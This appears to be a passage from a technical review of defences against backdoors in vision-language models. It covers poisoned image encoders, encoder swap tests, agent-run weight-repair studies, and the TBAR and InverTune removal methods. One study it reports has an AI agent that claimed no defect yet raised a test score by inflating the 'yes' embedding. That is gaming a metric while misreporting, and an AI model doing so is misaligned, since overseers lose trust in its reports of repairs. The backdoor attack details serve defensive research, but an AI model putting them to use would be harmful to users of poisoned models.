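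Liu and Zhang poisoned the encoders used by two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and had them caption triggered pictures from five datasets. The captions named the main subject of the target image 98–100% of the time. On eight benchmarks, the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6%, while LLaVA's scores on ordinary pictures fell by only 1.4 points on average. The encoder they tested in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA also worked in the 13-billion-parameter version without further backdoor training.

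These transplants show that the poisoned encoder is enough to produce the backdoor in several larger models, but the main experiments don't test restoring a clean encoder in a backdoored model.

Whether restoring the clean encoder would remove the backdoor depends on how the rest of the model was trained. If a developer puts the poisoned encoder into a finished LLaVA, the connector and language model are still clean, so restoring the encoder gives back the original model. If the developer trains the connector on the poisoned encoder's output, the connector could adapt to that encoder. But if the training data has no triggered pictures, the connector has no examples of the backdoor to learn from, so it would probably learn only to translate ordinary embeddings. The risk is greater if the training data pairs triggered pictures with the attacker's descriptions, because the connector or language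 model could then learn to produce the target too.

A connector trained on the poisoned encoder might also work less well with the clean one. For ordinary pictures, the poisoned and clean embeddings had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 for LLaVA's encoder, but only 0.85 to 0.88 for MiniGPT-4's.

No experiment appears to have tested directly whether the upper part of the model keeps some of the backdoor. A branch swap could test this, with the image encoder as one component and everything trained on top of it as the other. The tester would train the upper part twice, once on the clean encoder and once on the poisoned one, and measure target success in all four combinations of encoder and upper part. If the upper part trained on the poisoned encoder still produced the target unusually often with a clean encoder, it would have kept part of the backdoor.

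The fully clean baseline would be especially important here. Liu and Zhang also optimised noise of the same maximum strength against the unmodified CLIP encoder, and LLaVA named the target in 10–53% of captions, depending on the dataset. BadVision's trigger starts out as noise optimised against the clean encoder, so it may keep some of its effect after a perfect repair. A tester who expected the repaired model never to name the target might wrongly blame the connector for the trigger's effect on the clean encoder.

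### Correct diagnoses and failed repairs

When a backdoor survives a repair, it's hard to tell whether the tester repaired the wrong part or used the wrong method. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by planting faults whose exact remedy is known. These faults damage the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs without a trigger, so they aren't backdoors, but they let researchers score the diagnosis and the repair separately.

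Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, gave an AI agent vision models that might have been damaged while being moved to a new system. For example, the colour channels of the images might arrive in reverse order, or a layer's input channels might be shuffled. The agent could read the weights and run the model up to 50 times, but it couldn't use gradients or see the original model. It had to decide whether there was a fault, explain it and submit an edit to the weights. (In the first round, the instructions revealed that a fault existed.) The score for an edit was

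$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{faulty}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{faulty}}},$$

where each $s$ is the model's performance on a test set that the agent never saw. A recovery of 1 means that the edit undid all the damage, and Li and colleagues counted 0.8 or more as a repair.

They ran 183 tests on four models that classify images, label their pixels or detect objects. The agent repaired 123 of the 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 intact ones. Its success depended heavily on the diagnosis:

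| Diagnosis | Faulty models | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 124 | 115 (93%) |
| Partly correct | 25 | 8 (32%) |
| Wrong | 13 | 0 |

A language model judged the diagnoses against the answer key, and a second model agreed with it on 154 of the 156 it checked. The table doesn't prove that a correct diagnosis causes a successful repair, because a simple fault is easy both to diagnose and to repair.

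The nine failures after a correct diagnosis are more informative. In five of them, the fault was a shuffled layer. The agent had identified the layer and the shuffling, but still had to work out the original order of the channels (256 in the convolutional models). In one object detector, it switched off the damaged branch instead, and recovery was only 0.08. In three more cases, the model had lost some of its stored normalization statistics. The agent could only estimate them from new images, which gave recoveries of 0.59 to 0.72. The ninth case combined flipped filters with altered statistics, and recovery was 0.71.

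In all nine cases, the agent knew what was wrong but lacked information it needed to undo the fault completely. A clean reference supplies that information, which is why restoring an encoder can work even if nobody knows what the attacker did to it. Li and colleagues advise first comparing a faulty model with the original, if the original is available.

Agents also made good repairs after incomplete diagnoses. Six of the eight repairs that followed a partly correct diagnosis were on models with both inverted image colours and a weight tensor stored in the wrong order. Correcting the colours alone recovered 0.92 to 0.97 of the lost performance, so these models counted as repaired even though the tensor was still in the wrong order. In another combination of faults, a shuffled layer hid a flipped filter, and none of the twelve runs on the vision transformer and the pixel-labelling model found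 the filter. The agents stopped once they had dealt with the larger fault and the remaining loss looked like noise or a change in the data.

A backdoor repair can mislead in the same way. If restoring one encoder removes 95% of the effect, the remaining 5% may be noise, or it may come from a second part of the model that also carries the backdoor and would have a much larger effect with a stronger trigger.

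In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) checked repairs weight by weight. Aluguvelly planted three faults together in two small vision-language models, SmolVLM and LFM2-VL, by rescaling rows of the connector, adding noise to the image encoder and reversing the sign of some weights in the language model. An agent then tried to repair the models without being told where the damage was.

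At first, the agent had an accidental clue. The clean weights used 16-bit precision, but the calculations that damaged them used 32 bits, so many of the damaged weights had extra digits that no clean weight had. Rounding removed the clue but left the damage in place, and the models gave the same answers to every test question as before. In one further condition, Aluguvelly added random extra digits to the damaged weights after rounding:

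| Model and clue | Runs that mainly edited damaged weights | Damaged weights restored exactly | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy of clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM, original digits | 6 of 6 | 98.4% | 38.5% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| SmolVLM, rounded | 0 of 6 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 38.8% | 83.3% |
| SmolVLM, random digits | 6 of 6 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| LFM2-VL, rounded | 4 of 6 | 24.7% | 53.8% | 57.5% | 75.0% |

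With random digits, the agent found the damage and recovered most of the accuracy without returning any weight to its exact original value. With the rounded LFM2-VL, it usually found the rescaled rows, and in two runs it restored most of them exactly. Accuracy hardly improved, though, because the noise in the image encoder remained. On the same damaged model with its original digits, a run that corrected only the rows stayed at 53 correct answers out of 96, while a run that also removed the noise reached 73.

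One run improved the score without repairing anything. The agent reported no defect, increased the input embeddings for the word "yes" by 7.5%, and got twelve more answers right on a yes-or-no test. A backdoor repair could similarly appear to work by making the model less likely to answer "airplane" to any picture. Target success would fall even if the trigger still had its full effect on the embedding. To rule this out, a tester should check accuracy on ordinary photographs of the target class, as well as average accuracy.

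In 2023, Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing, a form of activation patching, with methods for editing the facts that a language model recalls. The tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit. Tracing finds places where restoring an activation brings back the original answer, while an edit has to produce a new answer, which it may be able to do from a different layer. The finding is about facts rather than backdoors, and it doesn't apply to encoder replacement, where the test and the repair are the same. But it's a good reason not to assume that the highest-ranked layer in a patching experiment is the best one to fine-tune.

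### Removing a backdoor without an exact location

Some removal methods need to know roughly where the backdoor is, but not which layer or neuron carries it. Abdelraheem and colleagues' method, TBAR, works on the weights of the whole image encoder. It first makes the backdoor stronger in order to learn how to make it weaker. The defender fine-tunes the poisoned model, whose weights are $\theta_b$, on a small set of triggered images labelled with the attacker's target. If the new weights are $\theta_{b+t}$, the change

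$$\hat{\tau} = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b$$

estimates the direction in which the weights move as the backdoor gets stronger. The defender then moves the poisoned model the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_b - \alpha \hat{\tau}.$$

The defender chooses the step size $\alpha$ by trying several values on a validation set. The method assumes that the backdoor and the useful behaviour depend on largely separate directions in the weights. If those directions overlap, subtracting the backdoor direction also damages the useful behaviour.

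When the defender knew the trigger, 2,000 triggered examples were enough. These are the results for the hardest of the three triggers that Abdelraheem and colleagues tried, a small patch at a random position. The second column is the accuracy that encoder replacement would give:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, original encoder | Clean accuracy, poisoned encoder | Clean accuracy after TBAR | Target success before | Target success after TBAR |
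|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 61.5% | 74.4% | 70.7% | 91.4% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 88.8% | 85.6% | 99.96% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet | 59.6% | 67.2% | 63.9% | 93.6% | 2.0% |

Abdelraheem and colleagues report that TBAR keeps about 96% of clean accuracy on average. The original encoder would already keep most of that accuracy, so a stricter measure is the share of the improvement from fine-tuning that survives. For this trigger, that share is 88% on CIFAR-100, 71% on SUN397 and only 56% on ImageNet. For the other two triggers, it is between 77% and 96%. TBAR is therefore clearly better than replacing the encoder on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet with the patch trigger its advantage is only about four points, and it leaves a little of the backdoor behind.

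The direction that TBAR finds can transfer between datasets. A direction estimated from a poisoned ImageNet model also weakened the backdoor in models fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and SUN397 with the same trigger, even though the SUN397 model had a different target. When the trigger is unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues use a reconstructed one, and report that this also works and preserves more than 90% of clean accuracy.

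A second method starts without knowing either the trigger or the target. Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, a defence presented in February 2026, assume that the backdoor is in the image encoder and that the trigger is part of the image. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Find one small disturbance that makes the model misclassify many different images, and see which label becomes more common. In a model whose target was "mushroom", that label's share of the predictions rose by 97 percentage points. The next label, "agaric" (another mushroom), rose by 2.
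2. Use that label to reconstruct a trigger. It needn't look like the attacker's trigger as long as it has the same effect.
3. Compare activations with and without the reconstructed trigger, select the layers and neurons that change most, and fine-tune only those until the trigger no longer affects them. A second term in the training objective preserves the model's normal image–text scores.

The last step used a single batch of 64 clean images, although the whole procedure used 50,000. Against Liang-BadCLIP, target success on ImageNet fell from 98.36% to 0.49%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. Across six attacks, target success ended between 0.02% and 1.02%. Clean accuracy fell by two to five points in five cases and rose in the sixth. On ViT-B/32, the architecture in Xiang and colleagues' audit, target success against Liang-BadCLIP fell from 99.23% to 0.17%, and clean accuracy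 fell by six points. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left target success at 91.61%.

InverTune chooses a location by looking at activations, which change both in neurons that produce the backdoor's signal and in neurons that only relay it. The method can evidently work without distinguishing the two. Having the right trigger mattered much more. Target success against Liang-BadCLIP stayed at 54.33% when Sun and colleagues skipped the reconstruction and used the general disturbance from the first step, and at 78.88% when they reconstructed a trigger for a wrong label, "bee".

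Clean accuracy was 56.48% after the failed "bee" repair, slightly higher than after the successful one. A defender who checked only clean accuracy would have preferred the repair that left the backdoor working.

*InverTune* compares its method with four other defences, all based on fine-tuning, but not with encoder replacement. The poisoned models started from OpenAI's public CLIP, so restoring the original image encoder would have been an obvious alternative. The method is most useful when the original encoder is unavailable or the poisoned one has learned something worth keeping.

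Both methods could fail on BadTextTower, where the text encoder carries the backdoor and the trigger is text. InverTune would search for an image trigger that doesn't exist. TBAR, as Abdelraheem and colleagues tested it, would adjust the clean encoder and leave the poisoned one unchanged. TBAR's approach might work on the text encoder's weights, but their main experiments don't test this.

### When to run a swap test before a repair

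An encoder swap takes little compute and is worth running when the defender can trigger the backdoor, has a compatible clean reference and wants to keep at least one of the poisoned encoders. If restoring one encoder removes the backdoor and clean accuracy stays high, the defender can simply keep that hybrid.

If that encoder contains valuable fine-tuning, the defender can still use the swap to decide which weights to give to a method like TBAR, and to check whether InverTune's assumption about the image encoder holds. The restored hybrid also serves as a benchmark, because there is little reason to prefer a selective repair unless it preserves noticeably more of the useful behaviour than the hybrid does, with target success about as low.

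A defender who can replace the whole model with a trusted copy doesn't need the test. If the trigger is unknown, the test can't be the first step. The defender could first reconstruct a trigger and use it in the swap, provided they also try it on the clean reference.

Going on to test layers and neurons is harder to justify if the only aim is removal, because it takes longer, the best place to edit may be somewhere else, and both removal methods work without it. It makes more sense when replacing the whole encoder would reduce accuracy too much and restoring one or two layers might be enough.

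After any repair, the defender should measure target success on new triggered inputs, including some with a stronger trigger. They should also test the model on the tasks it was fine-tuned for, because a general benchmark may not show whether the repair made it worse at them.
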